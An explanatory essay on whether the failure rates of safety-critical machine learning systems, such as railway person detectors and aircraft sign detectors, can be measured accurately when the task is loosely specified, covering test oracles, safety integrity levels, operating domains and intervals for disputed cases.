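# Whether the performance of safety-critical AI can be measured accurately when the task is loosely specified

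## What is measured, and what an accurate measurement needs

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage, such as aircraft controls, railway brakes, a reactor shutdown system or a radiotherapy machine. Before such a system goes into service, its makers have to show that it will fail rarely enough, and engineers have spent decades working out how to do that for hardware and hand-written software. In machine learning, which is newer, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, so the programmer does not write out the rules of the task. Developers now use such models in medical imaging, self-driving vehicles and avionics, often for tasks that are very hard to write out as rules, such as recognising a pedestrian.

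To measure how often a model fails, someone must decide whether each output is a failure. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but people looking at the same photograph may disagree about whether a person is "near" a railway track. Some argue that nobody can count errors accurately unless the task has an analytic specification, meaning a statement of the task that settles, for every input, which outputs are correct. Many machine learning tasks are loosely specified, meaning that they are described only by examples, ordinary words or human practice, which leave some outputs neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A disputed case is one on which competent judges reach no settled verdict.

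### From the task to the safety claim

One example is a camera system on a train that reports whether a person is on or near the track. Müller (2025) explains in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that self-driving trains must be able to detect obstacles, and that much current research is on neural networks for this purpose. Suppose developers test such a detector on 10,000 scenes, each a single image, and it reports either "person" or "nobody" for each scene.

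Several steps lie between that task and a claim that the train is safe. The developers write a specification of what the detector should report. They also need a test oracle, which decides whether an output passes and can be a formula, a reference program, a human or another model. Here the oracle is a group of people who labelled the scenes beforehand. Their labels serve as the ground truth, meaning the answers counted as correct in the test. The 10,000 scenes and their labels make up the test suite. Comparing the detector's outputs with the labels gives a failure rate, which becomes evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

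Each scene has two possible reports and two possible truths, so it falls into one of four cells in a table that engineers call a confusion matrix. The numbers below are invented.

| | Person on or near the track | Nobody on or near the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a person | 80 (hits) | 198 (false alarms) | 278 |
| Detector reports nobody | 20 (misses) | 9,702 (correct silences) | 9,722 |
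| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all scenes that the detector got right, which is (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8 percent. The miss rate is the share of scenes with a person in which the detector reported nobody, which is 20 / 100, or 20 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty scenes in which it reported a person, which is 198 / 9,900, or 2 percent. A detector that always reported "nobody" would be more accurate, at 99 percent, even though it would miss every person.

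The reason lies in how accuracy is calculated. If *p* is the share of scenes with a person, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then accuracy = 1 − [*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]. When *p* is 1 percent, even a very high miss rate barely lowers accuracy. The same detector's accuracy drops to 89 percent on a test suite in which half the scenes contain people. Accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, which no railway would do. Müller notes that collisions with people are typically fatal, while a false alarm may lead to needless braking and a delay. Delays still matter, and in the invented test 198 of the 278 alarms are false, so a driver or an automatic brake would be reacting to nothing in about seven of every ten alarms.

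### Where the number can go wrong

Changing the specification can change the miss rate even when the detector stays the same. Hosain and Kapoor (2025), in *Detection of Rail Line Track and Human Beings Near the Track*, describe a detector built on YOLOv5, an object-detection model, and set the range for people near the track at one metre. Suppose the labellers of the 10,000 scenes had used two metres, ten of the 20 people the detector missed stood between one and two metres from the rail, and everyone it found stood within one metre. Under the one-metre rule, those ten scenes move into the "nobody" column. That leaves 10 misses in 90 scenes with someone near the track, so the miss rate falls from 20 percent to 11. Both rates are counted correctly, but which one matters depends on the distance at which a person is in danger, and the labellers cannot determine that from the picture.

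The oracle can be wrong even when the specification is clear. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that distant objects are ambiguous, especially in low light, fog or snow, and that human annotators sometimes omit a bounding box, misplace it or mislabel it. The report is concerned with how these labelling errors harm training, but they also make a test less accurate. The worst errors are those that the labellers and the detector share. If both overlooked the same ten dark figures at dusk, the test counts the detector as correct all ten times. The true miss rate is then 30 in 110, or 27 percent, and the table does not reveal the error.

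The measurement also depends on the choice of scenes. Müller's experiments used image sequences from two railway datasets. The OSDaR23 sequences show ordinary people waiting or walking at public stations, and the RailGoerl24 sequences show people in a shunting yard, some of them crossing the tracks or lying on them. A detector might find nearly everybody on a platform but miss someone lying between the rails, so a pooled miss rate depends on how many scenes of each sort the testers include. Engineers use "coverage" to mean how much of the space of relevant situations a test suite exercises, given a stated way of dividing that space. That division is hard to state for images. As the National Academies committee points out, every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, and many projects use images collected for another purpose.

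Even with good labels and well-chosen scenes, the miss rate in the example depends on only 100 scenes, because the other 9,900 contain no people. A large test suite can therefore include few tests of the failure that matters, and measuring very low rates requires far more of these tests than the example has.

The last step is to apply the test result to the system in service. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which works with the ethical principles of the US Department of Defense, gives a standard wording for the claim at the top of a safety argument. In substance, the claim is that the system will do what it is meant to do, and create no unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use and stays inside a defined scope. Engineers of automated vehicles call this scope the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as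 road type, weather and speed. A miss rate measured on summer scenes therefore supports a claim only about summer. The National Academies committee also warns that learning algorithms tend to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common. Its example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. A system also can't always detect that it has left its domain, because a vehicle, for example, may check for fog with the same imperfect cameras it uses to drive.

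A test suite that covers too little, or a change of surroundings, can make it harder to measure any program accurately, even one with an exact specification. Only loosely specified tasks have the further problems that the boundary of "near" moves and that labellers disagree on the labels.

### Errors, hazards and the right specification

An error here is an output that does not meet the specification of the component that produced it. A hazardous failure is behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm. Either can occur without the other. If the detector misses a person in one image but finds them in the next, a tenth of a second later, it has made an error, but the train can still brake in time. If it correctly reports a person who is too close for the train to stop, there is a hazard without a detection error. Müller writes that human drivers judge the risk of a collision from a person's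 position, movement and apparent intentions, not just their presence. A component that only detects people does not assess this risk, and its miss rate does not measure how well the risk is assessed.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration to aircraft manufacturers, makes a similar distinction in different terms. An "error" is a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers, a "failure" is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and a "failure condition" is the resulting effect on the aeroplane or the people in and around it. The agency sets its strictest probability limits for failure conditions.

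The gap between component and system calls for two kinds of checking: verification that the system meets its specification, and validation that the specification is the right one. The FAA expects manufacturers to validate that their requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them. A detector could pass verification against a one-metre rule without error and still give no warning of a child running towards the rails from three metres away. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the same weakness in mobile robots for open work yards. If the safety engineers overlooked a type of moving object, the robot may evade it wrongly while behaving exactly as specified.

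Machine learning relies more heavily on validation than ordinary engineering does. In ordinary engineering, each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, the National Academies committee writes, the specification is the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. The committee recommends that several teams draw up their requirements independently, and would treat good agreement among them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This seems a sensible way to catch one team's oversight, but it would not reveal a situation that none of the teams had imagined.

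### How low the failure rate has to be

Safety engineers start from tolerable risk, the risk that society accepts in a given context. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. For electronic and programmable systems in many industries, the international standard IEC 61508 translates tolerable risk into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The National Academies committee suggests SIL 1 for traffic lights at an intersection and SIL 4 for the electronic flight controls of an aircraft. Each level has two scales, one for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency stop, and one for functions that run continuously. The ranges below agree with those in Engineers Ireland's overview, *Safety integrity levels*.

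| Level | Probability of failure each time the function is needed | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For large aeroplanes, the FAA asks that any catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane, have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. This average is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total expected flight hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, the condition would be expected to occur 0.1 times in 100 million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from dividing a target of one accident in 10 million hours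 among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and uses calculated values to supplement engineering judgment, not to replace it.

Learned classifiers have fallen far short of this. In 2022 Adler and Klaes put the likelihood of misclassification for common tasks at between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, whereas SIL 4 requires 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand. Three years later the National Academies committee still described a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, as excellent performance, and it judged the gap between that and 10⁻⁹ "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". A model's ImageNet score does not measure how a detector performs in service. The 5 percent figure also adds little to earlier results. *Estimating the Brittleness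 of AI* (Lohn, 2020) had already reported accuracy in the upper nineties of percent for leading models when the scoring allowed five guesses per image.

These comparisons also mix errors per image with failures per hour, and converting one to the other can make a system look much worse. Lohn did the conversion for a system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, counting every wrong image as a failure. Even the lax aviation target of one failure in a thousand hours would require an accuracy of 0.99999997 per image. At that speed, the invented train detector, with its 2 percent false-alarm rate, would raise 720 false alarms an hour on an empty line. Adler and Klaes caution that the probabilities in the SIL tables apply to random hardware faults. The standards class all software faults as systematic and prescribe development measures against them, so they set no numerical target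 that a neural network as such has to meet.

Lohn stresses that a system can also be more reliable than its parts if the parts fail independently or a human can step in. Suppose the train takes five images of a person before it must brake. If the detector has an independent 20 percent chance of missing the person in each image, the probability that it misses all five times is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. But if it misses people because they wear dark coats at dusk, it will probably miss the same person in all five images, and the probability of five misses stays close to 20 percent. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it treats the 10,000 scenes as unrelated images.

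## The argument that errors cannot be classified without an analytic specification

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. The argument that it cannot be measured accurately on loosely specified tasks starts from this definition.

1. To work out a failure rate, someone has to classify every output in the test as a failure or not.
2. Nobody can do that accurately without a criterion that settles every case.
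3. Many of the tasks that developers give to machine learning have no such criterion.
4. So nobody can measure the failure rate on those tasks accurately.

Sorting a list of numbers does have a criterion of that kind. The output must put no number before a smaller one, and it must contain every number from the input the same number of times. If the input is 3, 1, 2, 1, then 1, 1, 2, 3 passes. The output 1, 2, 3 fails because a 1 is missing, and 1, 2, 1, 3 fails because the 2 comes before a 1. A short program can check any output, and if two people disagree about one, they can recheck it to find out who made a mistake.

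The question "Is this a person near the track?" has no such check. Labellers working through the 10,000 railway scenes might see a woman on a footbridge above the rails, a worker whose helmet just shows over the side of a digger, or a man standing a metre and a half from the track. Some cases are hard to label because "near" is vague. Even a full survey of the site would not settle whether a metre and a half is near, though a rule in metres would. Other cases are hard because the picture is unclear. A dark shape beside a signal box was either a person or a bush, and someone at the site could have checked which, but a rule in metres would not help a labeller tell from the picture.

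### Where the parts of the argument come from

No single text seems to set out the whole argument. Its parts appear in work on software testing and on requirements for machine learning, and several people who accept one part reject another.

The oldest part of the argument concerns programs whose answers nobody can check. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if an oracle is possible in theory but too difficult to use in practice. Her examples include programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Such a program can have an exact specification, which makes clear what counts as correct, but its output is still hard to check. One of her remedies is to write a second program independently from the same specification and compare the outputs. This helps less with a person detector,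 because two teams may interpret "near" differently, and their detectors may then disagree without either being faulty.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle, in simplified terms, as a partial function that returns true or false for some pairs of input and output and nothing for the others. It defines ground truth more strictly than labellers do, as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. It also reports that most testers in industry have no formal specification and check outputs by hand, so missing specifications are common in software and did not begin with machine learning. Of the 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 that the survey collected, 317 deal with oracles that rest on a formal specification, and only 56 with what to do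 when no automatic oracle exists.

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry gives the machine-learning example of finding stop signs in images. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is a simple instruction, but Berry points out that nobody can turn it into a procedure that picks out all such images and no others. He concludes that a formal mathematical specification is impossible. He proposes accepting what people do in practice as correct and measuring how well the system imitates them. People label a set of images, and the system gets two scores against their labels: recall, the share of the correct images that it returned, and precision, the share of the returned images that were correct. The labelers get the same two scores, and their averages become the standard that the system has to reach.

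Berry's specification also covers how the system will be used, because the same scores can be good for one use and bad for another. He imagines 1,000 images, 200 of them with stop signs, and a system that returns 400 images, of which 190 have one. Its recall is 95 percent and its precision 47.5 percent. That is acceptable if the system is collecting training images and a person removes the mistakes. In a car, it would mean that more than half of the stops were for signs that did not exist, each with a risk of being hit from behind. Berry guesses that people would score about 99 percent on both measures, and he says someone needs to test this.

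Berry agrees that the criterion is missing but thinks measurement can go ahead as long as everyone accepts that the final decision is a matter of judgment. His method is weak on borderline cases. The set of labels gives one answer for every image, so when the others outvote a labeller on a half-hidden sign, that labeller's recall or precision drops a little, although nothing shows that the labeller was wrong. The labels don't record the dispute, so some of what looks like human error is really disagreement about the task.

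Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, comes closest to making the full argument. In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), he writes that an oracle may be an algorithm or a human expert, but it must judge by unambiguous criteria that it can justify. He applies this requirement to several systems, four of which appear below.

| System | What testers want to establish | Oracle | Evidence that testing can give |
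|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Safety properties, with a mathematical model of the system | Automatic analysis of runs | Conclusive |
| Classifier of cat and dog pictures | That each picture gets the right label | A person with unambiguous criteria | Perhaps statistical |
| Self-driving system in simulation | Formally specified properties such as traffic rules | Automatic analysis of runs | Perhaps statistical |
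| ChatGPT | That answers fit questions in ordinary language | A person with subjective criteria | No objective evidence |

The two middle rows count against the claim that everything depends on the specification. Nobody has a formal definition of a cat, whereas a program can check whether a simulated car broke a traffic rule. Sifakis still gives both systems the same uncertain verdict, because testers of either one lack a sound way to choose test inputs that represent real use. An analytic specification would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to measuring performance accurately.

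Three years later, Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguished more sharply between "technical" and "non-technical" systems. He calls a system technical if a predicate, meaning a condition that is either true or false, fixes the correct output for every input. Conventional hardware and software are technical, as are a minority of AI systems. Non-technical systems take in or produce language or sensory data, which somebody has to interpret, and he holds that test results for them are necessarily subjective. He makes an exception for facts, since a tester can check without ambiguity whether a model named the right capital of a country. A verdict on whether an answer was fair, in his view, has no objective value.

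A person detector is hard to classify as technical or non-technical. Its camera input would make it non-technical, but Sifakis's main example of a technical system is the self-driving vehicle, which also has to recognise people. The distinction seems to fit properties better than whole systems. On a single train journey, measurement can settle whether the train stopped before a signal but may not settle whether the shape beside the signal was a person.

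There is fairly good support for the claim that many machine learning tasks lack a criterion. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) compares machine learning systems with SQuaRE, a family of standards for software quality. It reports typical gaps in how the requirements specify the conditions under which a function should work and how precisely they describe the function itself. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) attribute the gap to the use of training data in place of a written specification, as the National Academies committee does. They ask what the system would then be verified against.

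The gap can appear even in programming, where one would expect exact requirements. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that turns the written description of a programming task into a formal specification to find tests that conflict with the description. Its trial used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, each with a disputed test. Over six runs of each task, the tool correctly detected the conflict 1,301 times out of 2,094, or 62 percent. Some of the remaining failures came from faults in the tool. Others arose because the test required something that the description did not cover, and formalizing the same description could not have resolved those.

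### Four objections

One objection is that the argument confuses having a criterion with being able to state one. People can tell cats from dogs without defining either, and on this view, labellers who agree on nearly every picture have enough of a criterion to count errors. Sifakis accepts this for his picture classifier, where he thinks testers can rely on a human judge even though nobody can formalise the property. The objection is right about easy cases, which are usually the majority.

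Detectors tend to fail on the hard cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* compares ten older pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a set of street photographs. On the subset of pedestrians known as "reasonable", their miss rates, averaged over several levels of false alarms, ran from 8.7 to 11.0 percent. On heavily hidden pedestrians, the reported rates ran from 32.6 to 53.3 percent. Labellers are probably also less sure about a person when only a shoulder is visible. If so, the disputed cases and the errors are concentrated in the same part of the test, and high overall agreement among labellers is weak evidence that they agree on the cases detectors get wrong.

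Reviewers can also agree on a wrong verdict. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of five short programs and asked four AI models to review them without a specification. One program broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury cannot serve as the main diagnosis. All four models missed the bug in all five attempts, while a test written from the rule caught it immediately. The twenty matching verdicts were therefore no evidence that the program was right. The experiment is small, and Zietsman admits that whoever writes a test for a bug they planted has an unfair advantage. The reviewers also lacked a criterion that existed in published guidelines, which differs from a case where no criterion exists.

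A more practical objection is that a specification can be incomplete and still cover the cases that matter. Any competent judge would agree that a detector should report an adult standing upright between the rails in daylight. If the specification covers that case and leaves out the woman on the footbridge, testers can count the misses that would kill someone and ignore the rest. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes partial specification, through requirements on the training data and its coverage, as common practice. It also mentions another approach, in which developers break a learned component into smaller ones with narrower tasks. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which also allows for incomplete specifications. They point out that some faults, such as a crash, need no specification because anyone would recognise them.

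Kroll and Berzins describe a stronger version, in which engineers set bounds and show that anything the model learns to do within them is safe. A railway might limit a train's speed so that it can always stop within the distance its track circuits have shown to be clear of other trains, whatever the camera detects. But that bound covers collisions with trains, not with people on foot. Kroll and Berzins also warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate and may change. In addition, the terms that define the covered part, such as "upright", "daylight" and "between the rails", have borderline cases. The objection succeeds against the conclusion as stated, because an accurate failure rate for part of a task is still a measurement, but developers would have to show that the other part is harmless.

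One could also object that using machine learning for a task does not show that its errors cannot be classified. Developers often use machine learning because answers are hard to find, but those answers may be easy to check. For example, the number of possible railway timetables is enormous, but a simple program can check whether a given timetable ever puts two trains on the same section of track at once. If a learned model proposed timetables, testers could count the conflicts exactly.

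Sifakis's own examples of AI systems with an exact criterion are chess programs and autopilots. The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal and who won, so anyone can calculate a program's record without error. They also determine, in principle, whether a move threw away a won game, but in most positions nobody can search far enough ahead to find out. Counting bad moves in chess is therefore a case of Weyuker's problem, with an exact specification but no practical oracle.

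The timetable case shows that developers' use of machine learning does not prove that a task is loosely specified. It is of little help with person detection, because a labeller who checks the detector's answer by looking at the same image is repeating the detector's task. Testers can partly avoid this problem by giving the checker better information than the detector has. They could place a dummy at a measured 1.5 metres from the rail, photograph it at dusk and score the detector against the known position. They would then know what the dark shape in the image was, but the measurement would not settle whether 1.5 metres counts as near. Staged scenes may also differ from those in service.

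The last objection is that every measurement tolerates some vagueness. A forester can measure a tree's height to within a few centimetres without a rule for where the trunk ends and the roots begin. Engineers also still estimate error rates for tasks like the one in the train example. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) uses obstacle detection for autonomous freight trains as its running example. And if accuracy required the perfect ground truth that Barr and colleagues describe, hardly any software test would be accurate, even for programs that have worked well for decades. The lack of such ground truth is therefore not a problem specific to machine learning.

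This seems to be the best of the four objections, but whether it succeeds depends on what "accurately" means. The argument is sound if an accurate rate is one exact number, with every case settled. It fails if the rate only has to be close enough for the purpose. How close is close enough depends on the size of the thing measured. An uncertainty of three centimetres hardly matters for the height of a tree, but it makes measuring the thickness of a leaf pointless. The failure rates that safety engineers work with are very small, so even a little uncertainty about which cases count as errors can make a measured rate useless.

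### The interval that remains

If some cases have no settled verdict, testers can report them separately instead of forcing each one into a column. Barr and colleagues' partial oracle makes this easy to express. Suppose that the oracle rejects a share *e* of the outputs, gives no verdict on a share *d*, and accepts the rest. Suppose also that it is right whenever it gives a verdict, which is a strong assumption about human judges. The error rate is then lowest if every disputed output was correct and highest if every one was an error:

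*e* ≤ error rate ≤ *e* + *d*

In another invented example, a better detector than the one in the earlier table makes 20 clear errors in 10,000 scenes, and the labellers cannot decide whether it erred in 300 others. Its error rate lies between 0.2 percent (20 / 10,000) and 3.2 percent (320 / 10,000).

The meaning of the interval depends on the kind of dispute. If all 300 scenes contain dark shapes, each shape was either a person or not, so one true error rate lies somewhere in the interval, though the labellers do not know it. If the dispute in every scene is over what counts as "near", there is no single true rate. Each definition gives its own rate, and all of those rates lie in the interval. No exact figure is available in this second case, so the argument is correct on that point. But an accurate statement is still possible, because "between 0.2 and 3.2 percent" is accurate under every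 definition.

Testers may be able to narrow the interval if the disputes have a common cause. Suppose that in all 300 scenes somebody stands between one and two metres from the rail, and that the detector reports everyone up to 1.4 metres and nobody beyond, so that it reports a person in 120 scenes and nobody in the other 180. Under a one-metre rule, the 120 reports are false alarms. With the 20 undisputed errors, that makes 140 errors, or 1.4 percent. Under a two-metre rule, the detector misses the person in the other 180 scenes, which makes 200 errors, or 2 percent. Under a 1.4-metre rule, it gets every disputed scene right, and the rate falls to 0.2 percent. No single distance produces 3.2 percent, because that would require one rule for the scenes where the detector reported someone and another for the scenes where it did not.

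The miss rate is much more sensitive to the disputed scenes than the overall error rate is. Suppose 5 of the 20 clear errors are misses, and 95 scenes clearly have someone near the track. Under the one-metre rule, the system misses 5 of 95, or about 5 percent. The two-metre rule counts all 300 disputed scenes as having someone near the track and 180 of them as misses, so the miss rate becomes 185 / 395, or 47 percent. Three disputed scenes in a hundred barely change the overall error rate but can multiply the miss rate by nine, because scenes with people are rare and most of the disputes are about people. A developer who quoted only the overall interval would hide the uncertainty that matters most to people near the track.

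Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the decision it is used for. If a railway would accept any overall error rate below 5 percent, the detector passes, since its rate is at most 3.2 percent. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the detector fails, since its rate is at least 0.2 percent. In both cases, settling the labellers' dispute would not change the outcome. If the limit is 1 percent, it falls inside the interval, so the test cannot show whether the detector passes.

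Comparing two systems is often easier than measuring the absolute error rate of either. If a second detector makes 50 clear errors on the same 10,000 scenes, with the same 300 in dispute, its error rate lies between 0.5 and 3.5 percent, a range that overlaps almost entirely with that of the first. But disputed scenes on which both detectors gave the same output do not affect the comparison, because the detectors are either both right or both wrong. If they differ on only 10 of the 300, the second makes between 20 and 40 more errors than the first, however anyone settles the disputes, so it is clearly worse. This favours the approach of Berry, who measures a system against people doing the same task, and of Sifakis, whose "replacement test" is whether one system succeeds wherever another does. A system can be better than the present arrangement without being safe, though, and a regulator who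 has set an absolute limit will still want the rate.

The interval also depends on how the testers decide which scenes are disputed. If ten people label each scene, a single dissenting vote might be a slip or a real doubt. Counting every scene with a dissenting vote as disputed makes *d* larger and the interval wider, while counting only five-to-five splits makes the interval narrower but risks treating real doubts as settled. Testers can choose either rule, but they should choose before they see which one lets the detector pass.

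The original argument mostly holds when the target error rate is very low. If the target is one error in 10,000, the upper limit of SIL 4 for a function that acts on demand, one disputed scene in 10,000 uses up the whole allowance. More testing does not help, because it reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If 3 percent of scenes are disputed, about 3 percent of new ones will be too. To support a claim of such a low error rate, developers have to bring the share of disputed scenes below the target. One way is to change the task so that the disputes no longer matter, for instance by requiring a report within one metre, forbidding one beyond three metres and accepting either answer in between.

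## Writing down what counts as an error

A railway that accepts either answer for people between one and three metres from the track has changed the task so that fewer cases are in dispute. Writing a specification mostly means making decisions like this one: in which conditions the system will work, how often its detector may fail, which wrong outputs matter, and what to do about cases that no rule covers. Each decision settles some verdicts in advance and leaves others to the people who judge the outputs.

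### Where the system has to work

The operational design domain comes first because it removes whole classes of cases. If the railway runs its camera system only by day, missing a person at night does not count as a detector error, because the detector should not have been running. If the train hits that person, the fault lies with whatever let the system run in the dark.

A simple way to set the domain is to copy it from the data. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this in an example with PointPillars, a model that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in laser measurements of a street. The domain is clear summer days in a small city, which are the driving conditions in KITTI, a public collection of recordings from around Karlsruhe, Germany. This definition excludes snow but doesn't settle whether light drizzle or a low sun still counts as clear.

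A description of the domain in words also leaves out how often each condition occurs, which affects the failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of people in dry weather and 20 percent in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is 2.9 percent on a railway where 5 percent of the people it encounters are in heavy rain, and 7.4 percent on one where 30 percent are. Both railways could specify their conditions as "dry weather and rain." In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) therefore treats a careful account of these frequencies as a key part of defining the domain. Testers can then sample scenes at those frequencies.

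Nobody has a reliable way to show that a domain is the right one. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls this an open research question. It suggests adding a safety margin around the expected conditions, or warning the operator when the system nears the edge of the domain, if the system can detect this.

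Some conditions inside the domain are dangerous too. A car whose electronics all work can still cause an accident because its designers did not foresee how it would behave in glare. Road vehicle engineers call protection against this the safety of the intended functionality. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the first version of the standard for it, ISO/PAS 21448. That version requires developers to identify "triggering events", such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can set off hazardous behaviour, and to assess what each could do. Developers can reuse these events as test scenarios, but the document does not specify concrete tests. It covers only driver assistance that a human supervises and, by its own account, is probably not enough for higher levels of automation. The International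 Organization for Standardization replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022, and in 2024 published ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

### How often the detector may fail

Once the domain is fixed, the specifier must derive the detector's required performance from what the whole system must achieve. Safety cases often lack this step. Salay and colleagues give the example of a published template. One of its sample claims limits a vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template does not connect the two, so a reader cannot tell whether 87 percent is enough to meet the crash limit.

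Pai derives a neural network's permitted error rate from an aircraft safety assessment. While the aircraft taxis, a camera films the ground ahead and the network detects No Entry signs so that the system can warn a crew heading into a restricted area. Because the pilots also watch for the signs, an earlier safety assessment rated a missing or false warning as a minor failure condition, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessors divided this allowance among the parts of the system and allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to failures to detect a sign. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

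The system has time to take 12 images of a sign before it must warn the crew. Ordinary software then counts the images in which the network found the sign, and confirms the sign if there are at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in each image, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

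where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be good enough for this use, although its error rate looks hopeless beside the targets of aviation.

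The derivation defines a miss as any output other than the sign with the right label and a correct box around it, and it sets how many misses are tolerable. It does neither for false alarms, because Pai considers only operations in which a sign is present. If the software confirmed a sign after a single detection instead of six, the system would fail only when the network missed all 12 images, and the same formula would allow a miss rate of 49 percent. A single false detection would then be enough to give the crew a warning, but the formula doesn't count such warnings. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

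Independence is the weaker assumption, for the same reason as with the person in a dark coat at dusk. If a network misses dirty signs in all 12 images and always finds clean ones, a 10 percent miss rate means it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. Pai agrees that the images are not independent, but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that whoever verifies them has to use realistic sequences and check the target for the whole taxi operation. This answer is sound only if the verifiers do both, because meeting the per-image figure alone does not protect the crew.

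### Which wrong outputs matter

Pai's requirement counts every missed image equally, which is reasonable for a sign that the aircraft is approaching. On a road, missing a car ten metres ahead matters much more than missing one parked in a side street. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish four kinds of perception error: a missed object, a reported object that does not exist, a wrong class, and a wrong measurement of a property such as position or size. They argue that the usual scores ignore how long an error lasts, whether the object is relevant to the manoeuvre, and how sensitive the driving software is to an error in position.

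Even deciding whether a detector has missed an object requires a cut-off. Benchmarks take the box the detector drew and the box a labeller drew, and divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. One benchmark that Piazzoni and colleagues cite counts a car as found if the result is at least 0.7 and a pedestrian if it is at least 0.5. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but a fifth of its width too far to the left. The boxes share 0.8 of a box's area and cover 1.2, so the result is 0.67, which counts as finding a pedestrian but missing a car.

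Salay and colleagues start from a stricter definition. They assume a task function T that gives the correct output T(*x*) for every input *x*, and they call any output that differs from T(*x*) a misperception. On its own, this definition requires an analytic specification, which a loosely specified task lacks. But Salay and colleagues count only the misperceptions that belong to a hazardous pattern, which combines a situation where wrong behaviour would cause a crash with the sequences of misperceptions that would produce that behaviour.

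Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that has stopped ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The automated vehicle normally brakes gently and stops four metres behind the car. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a crash. The detector processes ten frames a second, so the interruption has to last five frames. The vehicle also has a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, which drops a car only after the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames during an approach of up to 55 frames.

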